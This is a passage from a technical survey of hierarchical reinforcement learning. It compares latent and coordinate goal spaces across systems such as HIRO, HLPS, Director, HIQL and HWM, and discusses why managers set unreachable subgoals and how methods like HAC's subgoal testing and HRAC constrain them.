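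Part of HESS's success also comes from its own exploration method. In the same experiments, LESSON could not solve tasks that gave a reward only at the target, even though Li and colleagues considered its goal space good. Both systems control distances only between states that are close in time, so the two ends of the ⊃-shaped corridor can still be close together in the goal space.

### Gaussian processes

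*Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced HLPS, which treats the output of its network as a noisy reading of the true goal vector. It corrects each reading with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs should have similar outputs. Suppose two neighbouring states have readings of 2 and 1. If their correlation under the model is 0.9 and the noise has half the variance of the signal, the corrected values are 1.27 and 1.10. For two unrelated states, they would be 1.33 and 0.67. A sudden change in the network's output for one state therefore has less effect on the goal space if the outputs for similar states do not show the same change.

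Training adjusts the assumed noise level and how quickly similarity fades with distance. During an episode, HLPS combines each new reading with those from earlier steps, using a fixed amount of computation per step.

Wang and colleagues compared several systems over 5 million steps and ten runs. Their Ant Maze was half the size of the original in each direction, and the ant had to finish within 1.5 units of the target instead of 5:

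| System | Goal space | Ant Maze (%) | Ant Push (%) | Ant Fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLPS | Latent | 96 | 90 | 74 |
| HESS | Latent | 91 | 80 | 56 |
| LESSON | Latent | 89 | 74 | 54 |
| HRAC | Hand-chosen coordinates | 90 | 1 | 45 |
| HIRO | Hand-chosen coordinates | 71 | 0 | 13 |
| "Oracle" | $x$ and $y$ | 64 | 70 | 28 |

All three latent spaces beat $x$ and $y$ on every task. This nearly reverses the 2018 result, in which HIRO succeeded and every version with learned goals failed. HIRO's score of zero on Ant Push agrees with Liu and Jing's attempt to reproduce HIRO.

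These systems differ in more than their goal spaces. HRAC and the oracle both use hand-chosen coordinates, but HRAC is 26 points ahead of the oracle on the Ant Maze and 69 points behind it on Ant Push, so the rest of the design matters a great deal. Still, a latent space might do better than position because distances in $x$ and $y$ ignore walls. Wang and colleagues found that distances in HLPS's space roughly matched the number of steps between states, even across the whole maze.

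HLPS also performed better under random noise. On Ant Fall, when the ant's position shifted slightly at random at every step and the only reward came at the target, HLPS succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 54% for LESSON and 29% for HESS.

### Graphs of visited states

In the original Ant Maze, two points on opposite sides of the inner wall can be 8 units apart in a straight line but 32 units apart along the path around the wall. If the manager sets the point across the wall as the goal, the worker must first move away from it to get around the wall, which lowers the worker's reward. G4RL, the system in *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations*, tries to correct this with a graph of the places the agent has been.

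Each node of the graph is a visited state, and the strength of the link between two nodes is the number of times the agent has moved from one to the other. When the graph is full, new states replace the oldest. A network learns to give each state a code so that the dot product of two codes predicts the strength of the link between their states. If the busiest link has 50 crossings, a link with 40 has a target of 0.8, and two states with no link have a target of 0. Because the network takes any state as input, it can also give codes to states outside the graph.

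G4RL then adds this predicted link to both levels' rewards. The manager gets more reward for choosing goals strongly linked to the ant's current state, and the worker gets more for reaching states strongly linked to its goal. G4RL still uses the original goals and distances. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) presents G4RL as a way to improve the worker's misleading reward.

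Averaged over 20 runs, adding G4RL to HIRO, HRAC, HESS and HLPS sped up learning and raised final performance in every combination tested. The manager's extra reward helped more than the worker's, especially where task rewards were sparse. HESS and HLPS already had measures to stabilise their goal spaces, so G4RL's graph seems to provide a benefit beyond stability.

The training targets are quite local, however. Two states that are two links apart have a target of 0, just like two states at opposite ends of the maze, so any information about longer distances has to come from how the network generalises. The links also have no direction, which assumes that the ant can always go back the way it came. That is false in Ant Push and Ant Fall, where the ant cannot undo some of its pushes, although G4RL helped there too. Training took about twice as long, mostly because new states had to be compared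 with the graph. Comparing them only every five or ten steps saved much of this time, with a small loss in success.

In the tests without images, the graph also compared states by coordinates and joint angles that the researchers had picked for their spatial information, so part of the system still depended on a person's choice of what to measure, despite the learned code.

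## Can agents learn goals from images without position coordinates?

Even the learned goal spaces had some help with position, such as a top-down image or the target's coordinates. Hafner and colleagues removed both aids in Director, which learns its goals from a first-person camera. They compared what three designs received:

| System | What the ant observes | Training |
|---|---|---|
| HIRO | Body sensors, its own $x$ and $y$, the target's $x$ and $y$ | Random targets, reward based on distance |
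| Contrastive goals (image version) | Body sensors, a 5 × 5 top-down image, the target's $x$ and $y$ | Random targets, reward based on distance |
| Director | Body sensors, a 64 × 64 first-person image | One fixed target, reward only while the ant touches it |

Director's ant learned to reach the target in all four of the team's mazes. In place of coordinates, it had walls of different colours to help it work out where it was. The result shows that an agent can do without coordinates when places look different from each other, but it may not carry over to a maze of identical grey corridors.

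### From a camera image to a goal

Director first trains a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. The model compresses the history of images and sensor readings into a latent state $s_t$ of 1,024 numbers. It learns by rebuilding the current image from $s_t$, predicting the reward, and predicting each latent state from the previous one and the action.

Choosing 1,024 numbers at a time would be a very hard search for a manager. Director therefore also trains a *goal autoencoder*, which compresses each latent state to a short code and expands the code again. A goal reaches the worker like this:

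1. Every 8 steps, the manager reads $s_t$ and picks a code, which consists of eight choices from eight symbols each.
2. The decoder half of the autoencoder turns the code into a target state $g$ of 1,024 numbers.
3. The worker reads $s_t$ and $g$ at each step, picks an action, and earns a reward for making the latent state similar to $g$.

The manager picks one of $8^8$ codes, or about 16.8 million, by making only eight choices, each among eight symbols. Many codes share symbols, so what the manager learns about one code can help with others. The worker does not receive the code, so it is largely unaffected if the autoencoder changes which codes it uses for the same states.

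When Hafner and colleagues let the manager output all 1,024 numbers directly, Director did surprisingly well on some tasks but failed on tasks with sparser rewards. This supports their view that the problem was the size of the space the manager had to search.

### Why Director modifies the cosine

FuN's cosine compares a goal with the *change* in the latent state, while Director compares the goal with the state itself, so Director's goals are absolute. With an ordinary cosine, Director's worker could cheat by staying near the origin of the latent space, where a tiny movement can turn the state vector through a large angle. It could then quickly match the direction of any goal.

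Hafner and colleagues therefore use a *max-cosine* reward:

$$r_t = \frac{g \cdot s_{t+1}}{m^2}, \qquad m = \max\big(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert s_{t+1} \rVert\big).$$

The max-cosine reward equals the ordinary cosine multiplied by the shorter vector's length divided by the longer one's. If the goal is (3, 4), the states (0.3, 0.4), (3, 4) and (6, 8) all have a cosine of 1 with it. Their max-cosine rewards are 0.1, 1 and 0.5, so the worker has to match the goal's length as well as its direction to get the full reward.

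Two other rewards based on the product $g \cdot s_{t+1}$ also worked well, while straight-line distance did substantially worse. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the product lets a goal ignore a dimension by setting it to zero. Max-cosine only partly allows this, since a large value in the ignored dimension lengthens the state vector and can lower the reward. For the goal (3, 4, 0), the state (3, 4, 5) earns 0.5.

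### Training in imagination

Unlike HIRO, Director needs no relabelling, because its policies train on a world model's predictions rather than directly on records of what an older worker did. From a stored situation, the world model predicts the next 16 steps, with the current manager choosing the goals and the current worker choosing the actions. The world model can learn from old records because the effect of a joint torque does not depend on which worker applied it.

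The 16 steps cover only two goals, so each policy has a critic that estimates the rewards after the last step. For the manager, Director keeps every eighth state and sums the rewards in between. For the worker, it cuts the sequence wherever the goal changes.

This solves the problem of outdated records, but the goal space can still move, because the world model keeps learning alongside the policies.

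The manager also receives an *exploration bonus* equal to the autoencoder's error when it compresses and rebuilds a state. The autoencoder trains on states the agent has already visited, so its error tends to be high in unfamiliar places. Director scales the returns from the task reward and the bonus to a similar size, then gives the bonus a tenth of the task reward's weight. Without the bonus, the manager might keep sending the worker to places it has already practised reaching.

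In the ant maze used for the ablation, Director needed the manager to receive the bonus. Giving it to the worker as well made results worse because the ant's leg movements became too chaotic. Director did not need the bonus on standard tasks with short horizons.

### Results on Ant Maze and Pin Pad

Hafner and colleagues compared Director with two agents that have no manager. DreamerV2 learns from the same kind of world model, and Plan2Explore adds a bonus for situations where several predictive models disagree. Each ant maze episode lasted 3,000 steps. In Pin Pad, the agent moves a square over coloured pads and earns 10 points only after stepping on all of them in the right order. The screen shows which pads it has pressed, so the task does not require memory.

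| Task | DreamerV2 | Plan2Explore | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ant maze | Succeeds | Some early progress | Succeeds |
| Three larger ant mazes | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Pin Pad, 3 pads | Sometimes finds the order | Much better than DreamerV2 | Succeeds |
| Pin Pad, 4 pads | Fails | Earns some reward | Succeeds |
| Pin Pad, 5 pads | Fails | Struggles | Succeeds |
| Pin Pad, 6 pads | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

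Plan2Explore's ant often flipped over, so a novelty bonus was not enough without a manager to turn it into sustained movement. This fits Nachum and colleagues' finding that much of HIRO's advantage came from exploration. The experiments show that latent goals can work without coordinates, but because they did not include FuN or HIRO, they do not show that latent goals work better than positional ones.

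In these tests, Director's worker learned from goal rewards alone. This also worked on more ordinary tasks, including Atari games and walking robots, but Director performed somewhat worse than DreamerV2. When the worker also received the task reward, at half the weight of the goal reward, Director matched DreamerV2 and had a higher median score across 55 Atari games. The manager's goals may be too coarse for tasks that depend on fine control.

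### Goals from recorded data

Director has to explore to find its way to the target, whereas *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) learns from a fixed set of recordings of other agents moving around the environment. HIQL's manager learns to predict a latent description of the state $k$ steps later in a recording, and its worker learns which action leads there.

Both levels rely on a single value function $V(s, g)$, which estimates how good state $s$ is for reaching $g$. Every step away from the goal costs 1, so without discounting, the value is minus the number of steps remaining. The manager imitates the recordings, but it gives each example the weight

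$$\exp\big(\beta\,[V(s_{t+k}, g) - V(s_t, g)]\big),$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly it prefers progress. Suppose the agent is 50 steps from its goal. In one recording, the state $k$ steps later is 30 steps away, and in another it is 45 steps away. If $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are about 7.4 and 1.6, so the manager mostly learns to ask for the state that made more progress. The worker uses the same formula for single actions, with the manager's goal in place of the final one.

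This split helps because value estimates are noisier for distant goals. One step in the wrong direction changes the true value very little, and the noise can easily hide this change. Park and colleagues analyse an agent on a line, assuming the noise is proportional to the distance to the goal. If the goal is 50 steps away and the noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the distance, a single policy chooses the wrong direction 39% of the time. For a two-level policy with subgoals 7 steps ahead, their upper bound on this error rate is about 5%.

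The calculation assumes that errors in neighbouring states are independent, which is unlikely for a neural network. But the pattern also held in image-based mazes. In unfamiliar mazes, HIQL chose the correct action for distant goals 60% of the time, compared with 48% for a similar method without a manager.

HIQL's latent description $\phi$ comes from a layer inside the value function. Park and colleagues prove that, in an environment without randomness, if $\phi(g)$ is enough to compute the optimal value from every state, it is also enough to choose the best action. In their experiments, they also gave $\phi$ the current state because this worked better. The proof does not cover that version, and the counterexample from Hyeon and colleagues, an unsigned distance between state and goal, applies to it.

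### Latent goals against whole states

Park and colleagues also ran HIQL without $\phi$, so that the manager predicted a complete state. This is a cleaner comparison of latent and raw-state goals than most, because the recordings and the training method stayed the same:

| Tasks | Latent goals | Whole states as goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ant mazes, average of six datasets | 73 | 76 |
| Kitchen robot, "partial" data | 65 | 46 |
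| Kitchen robot, "mixed" data | 68 | 37 |
| CALVIN robot arm | 44 | 23 |

Latent goals made no clear difference in the mazes, but they helped considerably on the kitchen tasks. Agents with latent goals also scored higher on CALVIN, but that gap is less certain because results varied so much between runs.

Whole-observation goals mostly failed in the contrastive study but did much better in these mazes, probably because HIQL depends less on the choice of goal space. Its manager imitates states from the recordings, so it doesn't have to search through impossible combinations of joint angles. Its worker learns from the value function rather than from a straight-line distance that counts every joint velocity.

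The ant's position was part of the state in those mazes. In a visual version of the large maze, the agent received a camera image and body readings but no global coordinates. It could use the walls and the colour of the floor to find its way. HIQL scored 81 and 78 on the two datasets that also had state-based versions, about 8 points below its score with position on each. On a third visual dataset it scored 46, twice the score of the method without a manager.

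In HIQL, only the worker's training requires a record of the actions agents took, so video without action labels can still train the manager. When Park and colleagues kept the labels for only a quarter of the recordings, success stayed at about 88% in one large maze but fell from 53% to 38% in an even larger one.

HIQL soon became a standard baseline. *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data, compared six methods and found that HIQL tended to do well across all types of task. *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a successor, HIFQL, and compares it with the same six methods on state and image tasks. Some of these tasks require the agent to combine parts of separate recordings into a route that no single recording contains.

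### Searching for goals with a world model

The stronger methods competing with HIQL in 2026 choose their goals by search. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta and New York University, introduced HWM, which has no manager policy and no task reward. Its upper level searches over sequences of *macro-actions*, short codes that each represent a series of ordinary actions. A world model predicts where each sequence would lead, and the upper level picks the one predicted to end closest to the final goal in latent space. The first predicted state in that sequence becomes the goal for a lower-level search over actions.

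HWM did better than HIQL on pushing a T-shaped block to a target (Push-T) and on crossing mazes with unfamiliar layouts, especially when the goal was far away:

| Task and distance to the goal | HIQL (%) | Search without intermediate goals (%) | HWM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, 25 steps | 55 | 84 | 89 |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 30 | 55 | 78 |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 20 | 17 | 61 |
| Maze, 5–8 cells | 88 | 100 | 100 |
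| Maze, 9–12 cells | 73 | 84 | 95 |
| Maze, 13–16 cells | 48 | 44 | 83 |

On a real robot arm, HWM picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 70% of trials, given one picture of the finished scene. The search without intermediate goals never succeeded, because the arm first has to move away from its final position to grasp the cup. When people supplied a picture of the grasp as an intermediate goal, the same search succeeded 80% of the time. The world model was evidently good enough for the task, and the search had failed because it lacked a suitable goal.

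Three related systems appeared in October 2026. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own latent space. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) replaces HWM's upper-level search with a small trained network. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ID-WM, whose upper level searches over random noise. A diffusion model, the kind of network used in image generators, turns each noise vector into a state that the agent could reach within a set number of steps. The ID-WM paper reports a 135% improvement over single-level planning.

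The upper levels of HWM and its two closest relatives differ in output more than in input:

| System | Output of the upper level | Information about position |
|---|---|---|
| HWM | A predicted latent state | The gripper's pose for the robot arm, the agent's position in Push-T, a top-down image in the mazes |
| H-JEPA | A predicted latent state in the upper level's own space | Images, plus proprioception in the ant maze |
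| Xiang and Liu | A vector that a frozen world model turns into a latent state | Images, plus proprioception in the ant maze |

Proprioception normally means readings from the agent's own body, but in HWM's Push-T data it also includes the agent's position. The ant maze scores of H-JEPA and of Xiang and Liu's method are therefore weaker evidence about whether agents can learn goals without position coordinates than the visual results of Director or HIQL.

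### Does the latent space or the choice of goal matter more?

H-JEPA trains each level to predict its own next latent state, and each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below. In the ant maze, the higher levels kept the ant's position but lost much of the detail about its legs, which swing too quickly to predict far in advance. LESSON was designed to learn slowly changing features, whereas in H-JEPA they emerged from long-range prediction.

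Success in the ant maze rose from 18% with one level to 39% with two and 73% with three. To test how much of this gain came from the goal space alone, Zhang and colleagues kept the search on the bottom level but measured distance to the final goal in a higher level's space. Success was then 31% in the two-level model, close to the full hierarchy's 39%, but at most 22% in the three-level model, so most of the three-level model's improvement also depended on intermediate goals.

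Slow features were less useful on real robot videos, where the scene changed from one recording to the next. Within a recording, the background is the easiest thing to predict, so the learned features represented the background but not the robot. Performance fell to zero until the team added an objective that trained the model to infer the action from two successive states.

Xiang and Liu improved success on three of four tasks without changing the latent space. They froze HWM's world model, kept its lower-level search, and trained only the network that steers the choice of goal. Success rose from 35% to 71% in the ant maze, from 51% to 70% on moving a cube, and from 72% to 100% in a four-room maze, but stayed at 49% on Push-T. When they instead placed goals at equal intervals along a straight line through the latent space, the ant never reached its target.

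In a smaller test, the network predicted the latent goal directly, much as HIQL does. It did worse in the ant maze (59% against 71%) but about equally well on the other three tasks. The benefit therefore came mostly from learning which goals to set, and less from passing them through the world model. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) similarly replaces H-JEPA's repeated search with a single pass that proposes plans.

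Search can also make latent goals harmful. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added an HWM-style upper level to a small, frozen world model. On Push-T with goals 50 steps away, success fell from 53% to 39%. The same lower level succeeded 73% of the time when given real future states from the recordings as goals, so the fault lay mainly in the goals the search chose. Keeping the search close to recorded macro-actions and following each plan through instead of replanning raised success to 64%.

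### Goals that do not describe a state

All these systems give the worker some description of a state to reach. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, do away with the target. Their worker is a sequence model, trained like a language model to predict the next action in recordings of skilled agents. The manager outputs a code, and a decoder turns it into a matrix $U$ that changes the model's internal activations $e$:

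$$e \leftarrow e + Ue.$$

One code might make the agent walk to the blue square, but the code doesn't have to resemble a state in which the agent is there. The worker also gets no reward for following it. The code works because the frozen model already contains the behaviour, and the matrix elicits it.

A learned switch, rather than a fixed goal interval, determines when to replace the code. In the recordings, it replaced the code almost exactly when the agent had reached one coloured location and set off for the next.

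Kobayashi and colleagues tested the system in a grid world and with a simulated ant. The agent had to visit coloured locations in a new order and received a single reward at the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model failed because random variation in its actions produced a success only about once in a million attempts. Training a manager to choose codes gave a high success rate.

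The method failed when the sequence model and the code system trained together from scratch. The switch usually fired once at the start and never again, which left the manager with no sequence of goals to learn. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the sequence model has to learn the behaviours first and then stay fixed. Their experiments are evidence about the form a manager's output can take, but they did not compare agents with and without position readings, so they leave open whether a manager needs coordinates.

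## Why do managers ask for goals that workers cannot reach?

A manager learns to choose the goals with the highest estimated value, and its estimates are least reliable for goals the worker has never reached. If one of these estimates is too high, the manager may choose that goal repeatedly. Levy and colleagues identified this problem in hierarchical actor-critic (HAC) and added a procedure to correct it. The goal space can make the problem worse, because many points in a box of coordinates or a latent space do not correspond to any state the agent could be in.

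A reachable goal is one that some worker could achieve within the goal interval, even if the current worker cannot.

### A high value that nothing corrects

HAC's manager gets −1 for every decision before the one that reaches the task goal, so without discounting, a value of −3 means the agent should arrive on its fourth decision. Suppose the manager is choosing between two goals. One is nearby on a good route, and the critic accurately values it at −3. The other is on the far side of the maze, where the worker has never been, and the critic happens to value it at −1. The manager picks the distant goal because −1 is higher.

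The worker uses all $H$ of its actions and stops well short of the distant goal. Hindsight then replaces that goal in the record with the place the worker reached, which trains the value of the nearer place. The distant goal still has a value of −1, so the manager will choose it again. More of these records do not help, because they contain only goals the worker reached in $H$ actions or fewer.

Levy and colleagues call this the most serious flaw of training with hindsight alone. It can occur even when the critic's estimates are not optimistic on average. If the estimates for 100 distant goals are spread at random between −10 and 0, their average is about −5, but the highest is usually close to −0.1, and a manager that looks for the highest value will choose that goal.

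Hindsight may also raise these values. In some of HAC's hindsight records, the manager chooses the target itself and earns 0. All these records start close to the target, but a neural network could generalise from them and give a high value to choosing the target from anywhere.

A less serious problem arises because hindsight trains the manager as if its worker were perfect. The manager may then choose a short route that the worker cannot yet follow instead of a longer one that it can.

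### Subgoal testing

HAC's remedy is to try out some of the manager's goals and penalise the ones the worker misses:

1. After the manager sets a goal, HAC makes it a test with a probability of 30%.
2. During a test, every level below follows its policy exactly, without the random noise it normally adds to explore.
3. If the worker misses the goal within $H$ actions, HAC stores a record that keeps the original goal and gives the manager a reward of $-H$, with a discount factor of 0.
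4. HAC also stores the usual hindsight record for the place the worker reached.

Because the discount factor is 0, the critic should learn a value of exactly $-H$ for the missed goal. With an ordinary discount factor, the value would also depend on where the worker stopped, which changes as the worker learns.

In the example above, with $H = 10$, the penalty is −10. If each penalty moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards −10, the distant goal's value goes from −1 to −1.9, −2.7 and −3.4. After three failed tests, which take about ten attempts on average at a testing rate of 30%, the manager prefers the nearby goal. A neural network's estimates will change less regularly, but in the same direction. HAC also limits the critic's output to between $-H$ and 0, so the value of a distant goal that keeps failing its tests falls to the bottom of that range.

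The effect depends on how far away the goal is and how skilled the worker is. If hindsight alone would give each goal a value of −3, testing changes the values like this:

| Goal | What the records show | Value with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Too far even for a perfect worker | Only penalties | Falls towards −10 |
| Within the current worker's ability | Almost no penalties | Stays near −3 |
| Possible for a perfect worker but not the current one | A mixture of hindsight records and penalties | −4.4, if one record in five is a penalty |

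In the last case, the manager would choose the harder goal over a goal valued at −5 that the worker can already reach, but not over one valued at −4. Levy and colleagues expect hindsight records to outnumber penalties for such goals, so the manager can keep learning about them while the worker improves.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) points out that the penalties bring back some of the non-stationarity that hindsight removes. A worker's result on a test depends on its skill at the time, and a record of an early failure can stay in the replay buffer after the worker has learned to reach that goal.

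### Two ablations of subgoal testing

When Levy and colleagues removed the tests from three-level agents, the managers always learned to set goals that the level below could not reach in $H$ actions. The estimated values of these goals were high. These high estimates are stronger evidence for the explanation than a drop in success would be, because they show the predicted error directly. The levels below also had to learn much longer sequences of actions than they had trained for.

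The other ablation penalised every missed goal, even when the worker was adding noise to its actions. This also performed much worse than HAC, probably because it made the managers choose goals that were too close. Noise is more likely to make the worker miss a distant goal than a nearby one. Suppose a distant goal is worth −2 when the worker reaches it and a nearby goal is worth −4, and noise makes the worker miss the distant goal 40% of the time and the nearby goal 10% of the time. With a penalty of −10 for each miss, their average values are −5.2 and −4.6. The manager then chooses the nearby goal, although the worker would reach both without noise, and needs more decisions to finish the task.

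HAC's grid-world version solves the problem without any tests. It gives every goal a very low starting value, so a goal that the agent has never reached cannot look better than one that has led to the target. This works in a table, where each value stays the same until experience changes it, but in a neural network, training on nearby goals can also change the values of distant ones.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Strict Subgoal Execution* that hindsight leads managers to repeatedly choose goals their workers cannot reach. Their system plans routes over a graph of places. If the worker misses a goal, the system ends the episode and gives the manager no reward for that decision. They tested variants on a maze where an ant must collect two keys before going to the target. A version with conventional hindsight for the manager learned nothing, but neither did a version that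 replaced their special record of failures with a standard replay buffer. Removing hindsight may therefore not be enough, because the manager also seems to need clear evidence of which goals failed.

HAC's explanation applies less directly to HIRO, which can keep the original goal when it relabels a record. If the worker attempts a distant goal and makes no progress, HIRO may store that outcome under the distant goal and lower the goal's value. But the manager's reward does not depend on whether the worker reached the goal. Wang, Pajarinen and colleagues (2022) argue in *State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation* that relabelling corrects old records but does not make the manager adapt to its changing worker, so the manager continues to set goals that do not suit that worker.

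### Coordinates inside walls and impossible poses

At the start of the Ant Maze, HIRO's manager can set goals up to 10 units either way in $x$ and $y$. This range is a 20 × 20 square centred on (0, 0), with an area of 400. The corridor is 8 units wide and runs east from the start, so the open floor inside the square has an area of 112, and 72% of the positions the manager can choose are inside walls.

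The ant can also walk only so far in ten steps. If it could cover 3 units in that time, it could reach an area of about 28 square units, or 7% of the square. A manager that chose positions at random would set an unreachable goal more than nine times out of ten, even if the goal ignored the ant's other coordinates.

Some combinations of those coordinates are also impossible. The simulator describes the torso's orientation with four numbers whose squares must add up to 1. If the ant's orientation is (1, 0, 0, 0), the manager can ask for a change of +1 in all four. The result would be (2, 1, 1, 1), whose squares add up to 7, so the ant cannot reach it.

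The share of reachable goals can shrink quickly as the number of coordinates grows. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) tested this with a moving point. In two dimensions, the point could reach 20% of a 10 × 10 square, because its second coordinate had to stay between −1 and 1. If every added coordinate had the same limit, the share would be 4% in three dimensions and 0.16% in five. As the number of dimensions increased in the experiments, the share fell, and methods that did not keep their goals within the reachable region got worse.

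A goal inside a wall can still be useful. With HIRO's distance reward, a goal at (8, 6), 2 units inside the wall, would still lead the ant east along the corridor. If that movement is useful, a manager trained only on the task reward is not penalized for setting such a goal. With HAC's all-or-nothing reward, the worker would get no sign of progress toward the same goal.

### Latent vectors that match no state

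Much of a latent goal space can also be empty, in the sense that its codes match no realistic observation. For image goals, *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2019) explains that real observations make up a thin surface within the space of all possible images, most of which are noise. Its method therefore searches for goals in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, which is trained so that its codes follow a bell curve. Codes near the centre of the curve correspond to realistic images, but codes far out in the tails do not, and an unrestricted search could choose either.

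The search can even favour impossible goals. Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2021), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals*, train a high-level policy to find a halfway point between the agent and its target. For each candidate $s_g$, a value function estimates the number of steps from the current state $s$ to the candidate, and from the candidate to the final goal $g$. The policy tries to minimise the larger of the two:

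$$C(s_g \mid s, g) = \max\big(|V(s, s_g)|,\; |V(s_g, g)|\big).$$

If the target is 40 steps away, a true halfway point is 20 steps from both the start and the target. But the value function might wrongly rate an impossible robot pose as 3 steps from both, and the pose would then score much better than the true halfway point. Chane-Sane and colleagues warn that the policy could choose impossible poses, unrealistic images or other states that only seem close, so they keep its choices near states the agent has visited. As in HAC, the error arises because the value function hasn't been trained on these goals and the search finds the ones it overrates.

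A latent goal can also become unreachable when the codes change, even if the manager and the maze stay the same. If a place 3 units east of the ant has the code (2, 0), the manager can learn to send the ant there by setting that goal. If a later update halves all the codes, that place has the code (1, 0). The goal (2, 0) now corresponds to a place 6 units east, which may be too far to reach in one goal interval, or, if the ant is near a wall, it may not correspond to any place.

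*Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs* (2023) limits this kind of drift with a penalty similar to the one in HESS. Stability seems to help. In the HLPS experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the manager's goals were reachable and mostly lay along the worker's path through the latent space. They attribute this to the stable goal space, although HLPS also differs from older systems in other ways.

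### Out of reach for whom, and for how long?

A worker can miss a goal for several reasons, and more training will fix only some of them:

| Kind of goal | Example | Would a better worker reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches no state | A point inside a wall | No |
| Cut off from the present state | The target in Ant Push after the block has sealed the route | No |
| Too hard for the current worker | A point 2 units away, for an ant that keeps falling over | Yes |
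| More than one goal interval away | The first corner of the Ant Maze, 16 units from the start | Yes, given several intervals |

The first two rows follow *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024), which studies agents that generate their own targets. In one of its games, the agent must find a sword and a shield and can never drop either. A picture of the game with no agent in it matches no state. A picture of the agent without a sword matches a state, but the agent cannot return to it once it has the sword. About 3% of the targets from one agent's generator matched no state, and about 5% were real states that the agent could no longer reach. Zhao and colleagues make a broader version of HAC's argument: ordinary hindsight trains an agent only on targets it has experienced, so its judgement of other targets may be wrong.

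A worker may also reach a goal on some attempts and miss it on others. Zhao and colleagues count a target as feasible if the agent has any chance of reaching it within a time limit. *S3* argues that the manager needs a stricter standard. Suppose the worker only sometimes gets through a narrow doorway but almost always reaches a nearby hallway junction. Both are feasible by the first definition, but the manager can plan much more reliably around the junction.

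A worker's limits can remain a problem even when neither the manager nor the worker is changing. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes robots whose planner produces images as goals for a separate controller. If the two train independently on fixed recordings, the mismatch between them persists, because the planner learns to produce what came next in the recordings, which its own controller may be unable to reach.

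A goal can be a sensible choice even if the worker needs more than one interval to reach it. Hafner and colleagues found that Director's manager often learned to choose the most distant goals its worker could achieve. If a goal is 40 steps away, the manager can keep it for five 8-step intervals in a row. The worker can learn such long trips because its critic estimates the rewards it would earn after the interval if the goal stayed the same. In one ant maze, the manager set more intermediate goals early in training and fewer later, once the worker could travel further.

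HAC penalises the manager for setting a distant goal whenever it tests that goal and the worker has not reached it after $H$ actions. Director's manager learns from the results of the goals it actually set, so a distant goal loses value only if pursuing it produces poor results.

Director's worker does not need to achieve every part of a goal. On a task where the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, the worker still reached the objects even though some of the manager's goals showed wall textures it could not produce. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports a similar result in a giant ant maze, where the manager produces a chain of latent goals. When these goals were converted into coordinates, the farthest was sometimes inside a wall, but the nearest was consistently somewhere the ant could go.

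## How can managers be kept to reachable goals?

HAC detects that a goal is too far away only after the worker has tried and failed to reach it. Several later methods estimate beforehand whether the worker can reach a goal. Some train the manager to propose nearer goals, while others leave the manager unchanged and filter the goals it proposes. These methods work well in mazes with known coordinates, but there is much less evidence that they work in latent spaces.

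### Distance in steps

HIRO already limits its manager to goals within 10 units in $x$ and in $y$, but straight-line distance is a poor guide to travel time. Suppose the ant in the Ant Maze is at (0, 3), just south of the inner wall. The manager could set the goal (10, 3), further along the same corridor, or (0, 13), on the far side of the wall. Both are 10 units away in a straight line, but the shortest path to the second is about 32 units long. An ant that covers 3 units in ten steps would need about 33 steps to reach the first goal and 107 to reach the second.

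Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure distance in steps. If $T_{s_1 s_2}$ is the number of steps an agent takes to reach $s_2$ for the first time after leaving $s_1$, the *transition distance* is its average under the fastest policy:

$$d(s_1, s_2) = \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[T_{s_1 s_2} \mid \pi\big].$$

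This distance depends on the best possible policy, so it does not change as the worker learns. It can also differ by direction, because some moves, such as certain pushes in Ant Push, cannot be undone.

The *k-step adjacent region* of a state contains every goal at a transition distance of $k$ or less, where $k$ is the number of steps in a goal interval. HRAC (hierarchical reinforcement learning with k-step adjacency constraint), a system by Zhang and colleagues, trains its manager to choose goals from this region.

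### Does the manager lose anything?

In theory, a manager can give up all its distant goals without losing any reward. Suppose the ant's shortest route to a distant goal $g$ takes it through the state $s_k$ after $k$ steps. The manager can set $s_k$ as the goal instead. The first $k$ actions towards $g$ are also a fastest way to $s_k$, because a quicker way to $s_k$ would give a route to $g$ shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. An optimal worker would therefore take the same actions for either goal, and the manager can choose a new goal when the ant reaches $s_k$.

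The proof requires a deterministic environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and Ant Push does not meet the second condition. The proof also converts each goal back into a single state, which is impossible when a goal is only a position. For example, an ant can reach (3, 0) on its feet or on its back, but the theorem treats these as one outcome. The most important assumption is that the worker is optimal, since a half-trained worker may respond quite differently to near and distant goals.

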